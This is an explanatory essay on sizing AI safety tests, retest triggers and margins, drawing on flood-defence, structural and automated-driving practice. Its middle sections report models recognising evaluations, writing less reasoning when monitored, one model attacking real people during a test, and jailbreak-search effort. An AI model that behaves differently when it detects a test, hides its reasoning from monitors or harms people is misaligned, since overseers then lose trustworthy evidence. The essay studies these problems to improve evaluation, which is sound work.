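Flood research has a partial exception, the *levee effect*, also known as the safe development paradox. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, leaves the rain unchanged but makes the land look safe. People build there, so a flood that comes over the top destroys more. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018) review this effect in *Hess Opinions* and add that protection can make people complacent and less prepared.

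Georgic and Klaiber (2022) found in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with land that had none, an effect that lasted for decades but weakened over time. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined records of thousands of US levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. They found that after a levee was built, urban growth sped up more on the protected flood plain than in the surrounding area, although some counties showed the opposite. They measured built-up land, which is only part of flood risk.

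Development can also damage the protection itself. In Niigata, Japan, a diversion channel finished in 1924 lowered the flood risk. In the 1930s and 1940s the city reclaimed land from the river, which looked profitable when judged on its own. But the narrower river could carry less floodwater, so the city needed another diversion channel, finished in 1972. *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability* (Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki, 2026) puts the cost of the second channel at 365 billion yen, or about $2.4 billion.

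A levee can still be worth building. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Mississippi in which levees raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them, but prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district studied. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, and the number of houses behind it grows from 100 to 500. If every flood reaches all the houses, the expected number flooded falls from 5 a year to 2.5, but each flood hits 500 houses instead of 100.

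Governments can limit the levee effect through rules on building. US developers have put 844,000 homes on flood plains since about 2000, but that is fewer than if they had chosen plots at random, according to Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024). Ding and colleagues think regulation may have gradually reversed the effect. Rules can also move development to the edge of the restricted area. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* reports that as much as 24% of US development lies within 250 metres of the official flood zones.

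Good test results may draw in wider and riskier use of an AI system in the same way:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure.

Suppose tests show that the pharmacy assistant fails a tenth as often as the chain had assumed. The chain responds by opening it to five times as many customers and dropping the pharmacist's check, after which the average failure does four times the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 2 times what the chain had assumed.

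The evidence that good test results lead people to put AI to riskier uses is indirect. Anthropic's data showed that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that people may use AI agents in critical national infrastructure and financial services, and that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes. Neither source measures how much good test results contribute to such uses. An evaluator can still ask how the owner would use the system after a good result, and calculate the risk of that use instead of the pilot's.

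### Attackers who search for the gaps

Customers usually ask odd questions by chance, whereas an attacker keeps trying until something works and then repeats it. Testers can no longer take the shares of use w in the sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … from logs, because the attacker chooses the conditions and favours those with a high failure rate f.

Suppose one unusual form of request makes the pharmacy assistant order a drug without a prescription half the time. Ordinary customers use that form once in 10 million conversations, or about once a year, so an estimate based on the logs would be one failure every two years. If someone posts the request online and 5,000 people try it over a weekend, about 2,500 will succeed, even though the logs correctly recorded how rare the request had been.

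The effort an attack takes is a more useful measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's testers needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though every system tested still had some weakness.

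If a search succeeds at a constant rate and takes T hours on average, then

chance of success within h hours = 1 − e^(−h/T).

Raising the average search time from 10 minutes to 400 cuts the chance of success for an attacker who gives up after an hour from almost 100% to 14%. But if 100 people each search independently for an hour, at least one is almost certain to succeed and can tell the rest. The 40-fold improvement therefore protects well against a casual attacker acting alone, but much less well against a crowd. Better tools, including AI models, would also shorten the search time.

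A fixed list of known attacks is the least informative test, because developers block the attacks on the list and the pass rate rises, while attackers try other methods. The evaluator needs testers who can see how the current version responds and change their attacks accordingly.

### Systems that keep learning

For most AI models, developers freeze the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before testing and release, so users get the version that evaluators tested until the next update. Under *continual learning*, the weights keep changing during use.

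*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses an invented coding assistant to show how a system can change after it has been tested. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacks it. It may also pick up knowledge of hacking from security researchers. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and new learning can overwrite it. The essay, written in January 2026, says that continual learning at scale has not yet arrived for the most advanced models and will probably take a while by the standards of AI.

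A system that only stores notes about its users is easier to test, because its weights stay fixed. The notes are part of the conditions of use, so an evaluator can sample them along with the conversations. The owner can also delete a harmful note.

Engineers also deal with structures that change, such as dikes that settle and pipes that corrode, but they usually know what kind of change to look for. A learning system could become safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. Slow changes are also hard to detect. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers and becomes 5% more common each week, it is almost 13 times as common after a year. An evaluator who checks 200,000 answers a week would see about two failures in the first week and four in the fifteenth, a difference smaller than its standard error.

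Oxford AIGI suggests *drift bounds*, which would trigger a new evaluation whenever the model moves too far from the tested version. For rare failures, how that distance is measured matters a lot. If the probability of any set of answers can change by up to one percentage point, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could rise to just over 1 in 100. A limit on the ratio is stricter, because if no answer becomes more than twice as likely, no failure rate can more than double. But the evaluator cannot check every possible answer, so would again depend on samples.

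During continuous testing, a model that also learns from the tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Its owner can avoid this by letting a copy of the model learn, freezing the copy, and giving it to users only after new tests. This loses some of the speed that makes continual learning attractive, but evaluators again have a fixed model to test.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a frozen model may behave differently in a test if it can distinguish the test from real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that companies' safety policies often require extra protection when a test reveals a dangerous capability. A misleading result can therefore lead directly to a wrong decision about protection.

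On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure doesn't measure how often the model answered the question correctly. If it also considered the question in 90% of real tasks, the 96% would be weak evidence that it could distinguish evaluations from real tasks.

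A model's written reasoning can also leave out things the model has detected. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. In the technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

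Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how, or how much, this awareness changed behaviour.

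Experiments by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, suggest that awareness can make test results look too good. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it had the opposite effect. A simple case shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests, never fails in those, and behaves in the others as it would in real use. Then

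real failure rate = measured failure rate ÷ (1 − r).

If r is 43%, the real rate is about 1.8 times the measured rate, and if r is 96%, it is 25 times the measured rate. Neither published percentage is a direct measurement of r, and the formula doesn't hold if the model recognises mainly the most dangerous tests.

Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, separate from the Hugging Face attack, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its stated belief that the targets were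 simulated cannot fully explain its behaviour.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, the two organisations closest to the data, disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

### From safe tests to dangerous use

More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, but some difference between testing and use always remains. *Bounding eval awareness of human-level AI* starts from this problem. Before release, evaluators want evidence that a capable model with hidden harmful aims would not cause a catastrophe. Good behaviour in a test is strong evidence only if the model cannot reliably tell the test from real use. To keep the test harmless, evaluators restrict what the model can affect,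 but a useful system must be able to affect something in real use, and a capable enough model might notice the difference. Measuring whether it does would require data from real use, which evaluators cannot safely collect until they have reason to trust the model.

This argument establishes that a difference exists, but not that a particular model can detect it. For example, a simulated pharmacy can return the same order confirmation as a real one. The difference is small for an assistant that only answers questions about medicines and much larger for one that controls a country's drug supply. A test can also reach real people even when its designers intended it to be harmless, as in Järviniemi and colleagues' case.

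One response is to make simulations so realistic that models struggle to distinguish them from real use. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often. This is encouraging for ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence about severe scenarios, which look unusual even when they are real, or about models with an incentive to hide that they have detected a test.

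*Bounding eval awareness of human-level AI* proposes using trusted people to estimate an upper limit on how well a model can recognise that it is being tested. A human red team using AI tools would work in some environments that imitate tests and others with real access to the internet and computing systems, and try to tell which was which. The team would also train a classifier on labelled transcripts of its work, because language models can infer a lot from small clues in text that people miss. If neither the team nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, a model of about human-expert ability probably could not either.

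The proposal depends on the team being at least as good at the task as the model, and on its environments resembling the real ones. People notice delays and know about recent events that a model may miss, which makes the estimate more cautious. But a model might use small clues to decide what to investigate next, while the classifier sees the evidence only after the people have finished exploring, which makes the estimate less cautious. Expert time is expensive, and the authors do not expect the method to work for AI far beyond human ability.

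A reader commented on the proposal that a good average result doesn't rule out rare settings that are easy to recognise. Suppose the team examines 300 randomly chosen real settings and cannot identify any of them as real. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of such settings could still be identifiable, or 10 million in a billion uses.

Evidence that does not rest on behaviour avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can look for the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and check whether those mechanisms are still intact, as Oxford AIGI suggests for systems that keep learning. These methods are immature, and a mechanism that works in tests might not work the same way in real use. Limits enforced by separate software, such as the cap on the pharmacy assistant's orders, provide firmer evidence because they do not depend on how the model interprets its situation.

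### Which earlier conclusions still hold

The acceptable risk for the whole period of use still applies in every case, because the owner chooses it. Calculated maximums, such as 15,000 tablets a day for the pharmacy assistant, also still apply as long as the software that enforces them works. The estimates are more likely to become wrong when conditions change.

| What changes | What the evaluator can keep | What the evaluator has to replace |
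| --- | --- | --- |
| Users respond to good results | Failure rates for kinds of use that stay the same | Forecasts of the amount, mix and stakes of use |
| Attackers search for weaknesses | Demonstrated failures, and the effort testers needed to cause them | Past frequencies, return periods and worst-case forecasts based on random queries |
| The system learns after release | Test scenarios, and estimates of use that does not depend on the system's answers | Measured failure rates, after any update that might affect them |
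| The model recognises tests | Estimates of how people use the system, and failures found in tests | Low failure rates and tail forecasts that assume the same behaviour in real use |

When a model may have recognised that it was being tested, bad results lose less of their value as evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated. A long run without failures, however, puts an upper bound only on the model's failure rate in tests.

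## Dividing the tests among likely, severe and unprecedented conditions

By this stage the evaluator has a sample of present use, some projected mixes of use and a list of invented scenarios, but can rarely afford to run them all as often as they should be run. A long agent task may take hours to run and grade, so each test of a rare disaster takes the place of several tests of ordinary use.

### When the mix of use is known

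If the evaluator knows the mix and wants the most precise overall failure rate, *Neyman allocation* gives the best division of the tests. Each group gets tests in proportion to its share of use, w, times the spread of its results, s, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains:

tests for group h = total tests × w_h s_h ÷ (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …).

For pass-or-fail tests, the spread is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the group's failure rate. The rule assigns more tests to large groups and to groups with less predictable results.

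The table divides 10,000 tests of equal cost among the three kinds of use from the reweighting example, at their present shares, and a fourth kind, bulk orders. Suppose one use in 10,000 is a bulk order, the assistant mishandles one bulk order in 1,000, and each such mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure.

| Kind of use | Share | Failures per 100,000 | Tests if all failures count equally | Tests if failures count by harm |
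| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 89.99% | 2 | 6,785 | 4,428 |
| Short agent tasks | 9% | 20 | 2,146 | 1,400 |
| Long agent tasks | 1% | 400 | 1,064 | 694 |
| Bulk orders | 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 3,478 |

Bulk orders cause more than half of the expected harm, but the rule gives them only five tests, which have a 0.5% chance of showing even one failure. That allocation suits estimating the overall number of failures, which bulk orders hardly affect, but not estimating harm. If s measures the spread of harm instead, bulk orders get about a third of the tests, and the chance of seeing a failure rises to 97%. These figures depend on the factor of 1,000, which is a judgement. With a factor of 100, bulk orders would get about 500 tests. A kind of use that has never occurred has a present share of zero, so the rule gives it no tests, whatever the factor.

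The evaluator also has to know the spread before testing. One way to estimate it is a small pilot, and *Position* (2025) describes a two-step version for language models in which the pilot's results determine how to divide the remaining budget. But a small pilot can miss rare failures entirely. A pilot of 100 long tasks has a 67% chance of showing no failures, in which case the estimated spread is zero and long tasks get no further tests. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that noise from a small pilot can make the rule less efficient than an equal division. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids the pilot by estimating the spread from the variation in a substitute model's answers.

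The gains can be small even when nothing goes wrong. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) relied on automatic scores to decide where to use human grading. On one data set, this reduced the mean squared error by 3% with one model's scores and by 7% with another's.

A simple protection is to set a minimum number of tests for every group and a minimum value for the estimated spread, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. For example, the evaluator could reserve 3,000 of the 10,000 tests for ten severe scenarios, with 300 runs each. If none of a scenario's runs fails, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. The other 7,000 tests still estimate the overall rate, with a standard error only about 20% larger than if all 10,000 were used for that estimate.

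### When the mix is uncertain

The reserve could be 10% of the budget or 60%, and the best figure depends on what happens after release. In the invented example below, an evaluator can afford one of three test suites. The numbers show how many serious failures each suite would miss and users would later encounter.

| Test suite | No drift | Projected drift | Abrupt new condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
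| Recent mix | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Projected mix | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Stress-heavy | 5 | 6 | 10 |

An evaluator who is willing to assign a probability to each future can choose the suite with the lowest *expected loss*. With probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the recent mix has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.2 missed failures. The expected loss is 3.5 for the projected mix and 5.5 for the stress-heavy suite, so the evaluator would choose the projected mix.

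The 5% is the least reliable of these numbers, since no record supports it. *Minimax regret* doesn't use probabilities. The *regret* of a choice in a given future is the difference between its loss and the loss of the best choice for that future. The evaluator finds the largest regret for each suite and picks the suite where it is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule, which it describes with the question "what happens if we are wrong?", to rank climate policies.

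| Test suite | Regret, no drift | Regret, projected drift | Regret, abrupt new condition | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent mix | 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Projected mix | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Stress-heavy | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Minimax regret and the more pessimistic rule of minimising the largest loss both lead to the stress-heavy suite. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the second rule as often too conservative.

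Minimax regret still depends on a judgement about which futures to list. Without the abrupt condition, the largest regrets would be 4, 1 and 4, and the projected mix would be the choice. Adding an extreme but almost impossible future can therefore decide the result. An evaluator who uses the rule should include only futures that have passed a plausibility check, and report which of them determined the choice.

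Water planners often use a third approach, *robust decision making*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. They start with a proposed plan, such as a mix of reservoirs, recycling and imported water, and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of futures with different rainfall, demand and costs. They look for the combinations in which the plan fails, revise it to cope with them, and compare the revisions' costs. They wait until the end to consider whether those combinations are likely enough to justify the cost.

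The same approach makes it easier to choose among the three suites. If the other two futures keep their ratio of 70 to 25, the stress-heavy suite has the lowest expected loss once the probability of the abrupt condition exceeds about 19%. It also has the lowest expected loss at a probability of 5% if failures in the abrupt condition do more than 4.3 times as much harm as other failures. People who disagree about whether the probability is 3% or 8% may still agree that it is below 19%, and pharmacists can judge whether a wrongly filled bulk order is more than four times as bad as a wrong answer in a chat. For an assistant that can order medicines, it probably is, which favours the stress-heavy suite.

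### The worst mix within a stated distance

Three futures are a short list. *Distributionally robust evaluation* considers every mix within a stated distance of the present one and scores the system on the worst of them:

worst-case rate = largest value of q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + …, for all mixes q with distance(q, p) ≤ ρ,

where p is the present mix and ρ is the permitted distance. A common choice of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …, which is zero when the mixes are identical.

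In the reweighting example, without the bulk orders, the present rate is 7.6 failures per 100,000 uses. Within a distance of 0.01 of the present mix, the worst mix has 2.7% long tasks and a rate of about 14. Within a distance of 0.1, the worst mix has 8% long tasks and a rate of about 36. Developers can also use such a set of mixes to improve a system. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) chose prompts by their worst-case performance and reports a gain of about 25 percentage points on a debugging task when the test conditions changed.

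Few owners could explain why ρ should be 0.01 and not 0.1. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, object that researchers choose distances such as ρ for mathematical convenience and that the results are hard to interpret and often too conservative. They instead set a minimum share of present use and score the model on the worst part that is at least that large. In the reweighting example, the worst 5% of use consists of all the long tasks and some short ones, with 96 failures per 100,000. They define the parts by attributes such as age or prompt length, because picking the worst individual results would only collect the failures. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest a share of 5%, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

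A more basic objection is that a larger statistical distance does not necessarily mean more harm. Increasing long tasks from 1% to about 4% of use, a distance of about 0.028, raises the overall rate to 20 failures per 100,000. Moving 7.4% of all use from chat to short tasks is an equal distance but raises the rate only to 8.9. The distance also becomes infinite as soon as a new kind of use appears, even if that use is harmless and accounts for one use in a million.

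The worst mix within the distance may also be one that would never occur. In a medical example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the computed worst case has doctors ordering fewer tests for sick patients and more for healthy ones. An evaluator can at least check whether a distance measure has correlated with performance in the past. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) sets up such a comparison with 192 splits of real user prompts.

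### The smallest shift that makes the system unacceptable

Evaluators can set an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest change in use that would make the system exceed it, instead of deciding in advance how far test conditions should depart from past use. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022), Namkoong, Ma and Glynn call the size of this change the system's *stability*. They compare this approach with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which convinced people partly because any hidden alternative cause would have had to be unrealistically strong. A safety claim is similarly more convincing if only an implausible change in use would overturn it.

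Suppose the owner of the assistant in the reweighting example accepts at most 20 failures per 100,000 uses. If long tasks grow to a share L while chat and short tasks keep their present ratio of ten to one, the overall rate is

3.64 × (1 − L) + 400 × L.

This reaches 20 when L is about 4.1%, so long tasks need only grow from 1% to 4.1% of use while the rest stays as it is. If short tasks grow as well, until chat is only twice as common, the limit comes sooner, at 3.1%. Under Li and colleagues' method, any part of present use that makes up more than about 31% of the total stays within the limit, but some smaller parts do not.

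The 4.1% breaking point is easy to explain to an owner, but it is only as accurate as the estimated failure rate for long tasks. If that rate is between 110 and 1,020 per 100,000, the range given earlier, the breaking point could be between 1.6% and 15% of use. If the evaluator ran 10,000 long tasks and saw 40 failures, the range would narrow to between 3.0% and 5.8%. This is a good reason to spend part of the budget on long tasks even though they are rare today. Namkoong and colleagues show more generally that stability is harder to estimate when the limit is far above the present average, because the estimate then depends on the rarest and worst results.

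Their measure covers only changes in the frequency of conditions that already occur. For new conditions, the evaluator can assume a failure rate and calculate what share of use those conditions would have to make up to exceed the limit.

| Assumed failure rate when customers' agents use the assistant | Share of use that breaks the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Always fails | 0.012%, or 1 use in 8,000 |
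| Same as long agent tasks (400 per 100,000) | 3.2% |
| At most 100 per 100,000, after 3,000 trials without a failure | 13% |

The 3,000 trials, if they are realistic, raise the share that the owner can safely allow from almost nothing to 13%.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to corrupted data, so the smallest damaging change can alter the cases themselves as well as their frequencies. For an assistant, the altered cases might include misspelled drug names or missing prescription histories.

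### How driving rules define coverage

Regulators of automated cars have had to decide which conditions to test when nobody can list them all. They start with the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Carmakers declare the domain in advance, which limits what the tests must cover, even though traffic within the domain can vary in countless ways.

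ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera misreads glare. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as minimising the unknown hazardous scenarios. Known scenarios need explicit evaluation. For unknown ones, developers must show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024). In the standard's diagrams, the area of each class represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, so a small remaining area of unknown hazards may still contain most of the danger.

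The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divides test scenarios for automated cars into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical (rare conditions and weaknesses of the system) and failure (broken components). As adopted, it also says that the values in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already observed. A carmaker has to meet an overall risk target and a separate one for each safety-relevant scenario, so good average performance cannot make up for a dangerous weakness at junctions, for example. When the car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it has to stop in a safe place.

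The regulation suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show this with 95% confidence, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death by the 3/n rule, which is more than three years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars. Scenario tests therefore have to provide much of the evidence before release. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment added rules for automated parking and removed earlier limits on the number of vehicles.

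The UN adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the drafts put more weight on the maker's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring on the road. It also lists a proposal to let assessors request evidence on scenarios the maker left out, including some outside the declared domain.

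*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage metrics for driving data. One measures how much of the design domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the other measures how much of the data fits the defined scenario categories. The first would show the pharmacy chain that its assistant is approved for Spanish-speaking patients on ten or more medicines but its records contain no such patients. The second would show which logged conversations fit no category in the test plan. Neither metric accounts for harm, and *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) leaves to future work the question of how much coverage is enough.

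Combinations are harder to cover. Six conditions with five values each have 15,625 combinations. As few as 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they would miss most combinations of three, such as the sequence of an account switch, changed units and a corrected answer that led the pharmacy assistant to a dangerous dose.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes design domains for AI systems in general, with categories such as application and users, and observes that AI auditors have given the idea little attention. A design domain suits the pharmacy assistant better than a general-purpose chatbot. The chain can limit the assistant to verified adult customers, orders of up to 30 tablets and at most 100 connected agents, and can have software pass everything else to a pharmacist. Other boundaries are much harder to detect.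 A car can measure rain, but an assistant may not be able to tell when an adult is asking about a dose for a child. Even for physical systems, a design domain only approximates real conditions, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out.

Driving standards also leave out some of the problems that matter most for AI. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes a framework for scenario-based testing that applies only to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. An evaluator who copied its categories would have none for testing how a system responds to a customer who deliberately tries to get drugs without a prescription.

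### Reporting frequencies and stress results separately

Suppose an evaluator runs 9,000 randomly sampled cases with one failure and 1,000 stress tests with 60 failures. The pooled failure rate is 0.61%. For the same system, 8,000 sampled cases and 2,000 stress tests would have given a pooled rate of about 1.2%. The pooled rate depends on how the evaluator divided the tests, so it does not predict how often the system will fail in use.

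Leaving out the stress results would be no better. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that a good average can hide rare but severe failures, and that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might meet. In Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers, nine substantively discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample is tiny and only one person coded it, these counts are weak evidence about alignment papers in general.

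The template below keeps the two kinds of evidence apart.

| Item | Frequency estimates | Stress results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Estimate how often the system fails in a stated mix of use | Find severe conditions in which the system fails |
| Cases | Random sample, with its dates and exclusions | List of scenarios, with the author of each and any precedent |
| Weights | Shares of use, now and in each projected future | None |
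| Amount of testing | Number of tests for each kind of use | Number of runs for each scenario and its milder versions |
| Result | Failures per 100,000 uses, with an interval, for each mix | Failures out of runs for each scenario, with the worst harm each could cause |
| Breaking point | Smallest change in the mix that exceeds the acceptable rate | Mildest version of the scenario that caused a failure |
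| Gaps | Kinds of use missing from the sample | Permitted conditions that nobody tested |

An evaluator can move a stress result to the left-hand column only with evidence of how often its conditions occur. If 6% of runs fail when 100 customer agents connect at once, that figure stays in the right-hand column until the evaluator can tell from logs how often that many agents connect. The owner should set a separate acceptance rule for each column, as the EU does with its overall and scenario targets, so that a low failure rate in ordinary chats cannot offset a scenario in which the assistant orders a lethal dose.

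## Safety margins, monitoring and dates for retesting

Some error remains however well an evaluator divides the tests, because samples are small and use keeps changing. Engineers allow for such error when they design a structure, and they keep measuring after they build it. An AI owner can do both, but has to repeat the measurements over months instead of decades.

### Freeboard and safety factors

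*Freeboard* is extra height above the design flood. To count as protection on US federal flood maps, a river levee normally needs three feet of freeboard above the 1% flood, and another foot near bridges. The extra height allows for waves, debris, settling ground and errors in the flood estimate.

How much protection an extra metre of dike adds depends on how quickly higher peaks become rarer. Raising the hypothetical 11.5 m dike by a metre would cut its 50-year risk from 5% to about 3%. If peaks beyond the 5% level became rarer faster, with a shape parameter of zero, the same metre would cut the risk to about 2%.

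Structural engineers usually apply a separate factor to each source of uncertainty. They multiply every load by a *load factor* γ, usually above one, and the calculated strength R by a *resistance factor* φ below one, and require that

φR ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …,

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the loads. A common US combination uses 1.2 for a building's own weight and 1.6 for people and furniture, which are harder to predict. For a steel beam in bending, φ is typically 0.9. If the two loads are 100 and 60 kilonewtons, the beam needs a calculated strength of (1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 60) ÷ 0.9 = 240, or 1.5 times the expected load. Code committees choose the factors to meet target reliabilities.

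An evaluator can apply a resistance factor by using the pessimistic end of a test result. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate to plan with is 100 per 100,000, not zero. The equivalent of a load factor is to test beyond present use and permit less than the tests covered. The pharmacy chain might choose these invented figures:

| Condition | Present peak | Permitted | Tested up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
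| Messages in one conversation | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| Actions in one task | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Customers' agents connected at once | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |

The safety margin is the gap between the last two columns. The gap between the first two is room for growth, which the chain will use up. Testing each condition separately doesn't show what happens when a 200-action task runs while 100 agents are connected, so some tests should combine the permitted maximums.

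Making test tasks longer doesn't always make them much harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed how 26 AI systems did on 228 software tasks for which human completion times had been measured or estimated. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Testing on tasks four times as long as those expected in use therefore adds little margin if the expected tasks take 5 minutes, but much more if they take an hour.

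### Failing gradually

Engineers also plan for loads that exceed the margin. They design steel frames to bend visibly before they break, and reinforced concrete beams so that the steel stretches before the concrete crushes. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Army Corps of Engineers rebuilt New Orleans' defences to keep out a 100-year storm surge, and strengthened them so that a 500-year surge could spill over without breaching them. A breach can cause much more flooding than a spill because it can let a lake drain into the city.

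An AI system fails gradually if it loses permissions before it does serious harm. The pharmacy assistant could stop placing orders but continue to answer questions and pass difficult cases to a pharmacist. If the chain holds automatic orders for two hours before dispatch, staff who notice a bad pattern within that time can cancel them all.

The pharmacists who serve as the fallback also have limited capacity. If they can handle 200 referrals a day, they won't cope with 2,000, and may start approving orders without reading them. The chain should test the handover at the volume it would face when many conversations reach a limit at once.

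### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

A margin large enough for every possible future is often unaffordable. The Environment Agency faced this problem on the tidal Thames, where London relies on river walls and the Thames Barrier, a set of gates that close against storm surges. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, assumed about 90 cm of sea level rise by 2100, but also covered what to build if extreme water levels rose by as much as 2.7 m. The agency could delay choosing the larger works, and it set out which measurements would lead it to bring them forward.

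The plan has ten indicators. Three cover the water (mean sea level, peak surge tides and peak river flows) and two cover the defences (their condition and how often the barrier closes). The others cover development on the flood plain, erosion and deposits, habitats, land-use planning, and attitudes to flood risk. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten.

Barrier closures show how a threshold works. Each closure takes time away from maintenance, so the agency wants to keep the average to about 50 a year. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14 alone. One such winter doesn't require a new barrier, but if closures kept rising, the defences upstream would need to provide more of the protection.

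In 2023 the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the barrier and to have the upgraded or new one working by 2070, which leaves 30 years for design, approval and construction. If sea level rises faster than expected, the 2040 and 2070 dates will move earlier.

Monitoring can also show that a structure is likely to last longer than planned. The barrier's designers allowed for about 8 mm of sea level rise a year and expected it to meet its standard until 2030. The sea rose more slowly, which is one reason the agency now expects the barrier to last until 2070.

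### Triggers for an AI service

The trigger has to come before the limit, because retesting takes time. If the measured quantity doubles at a steady rate,

trigger = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

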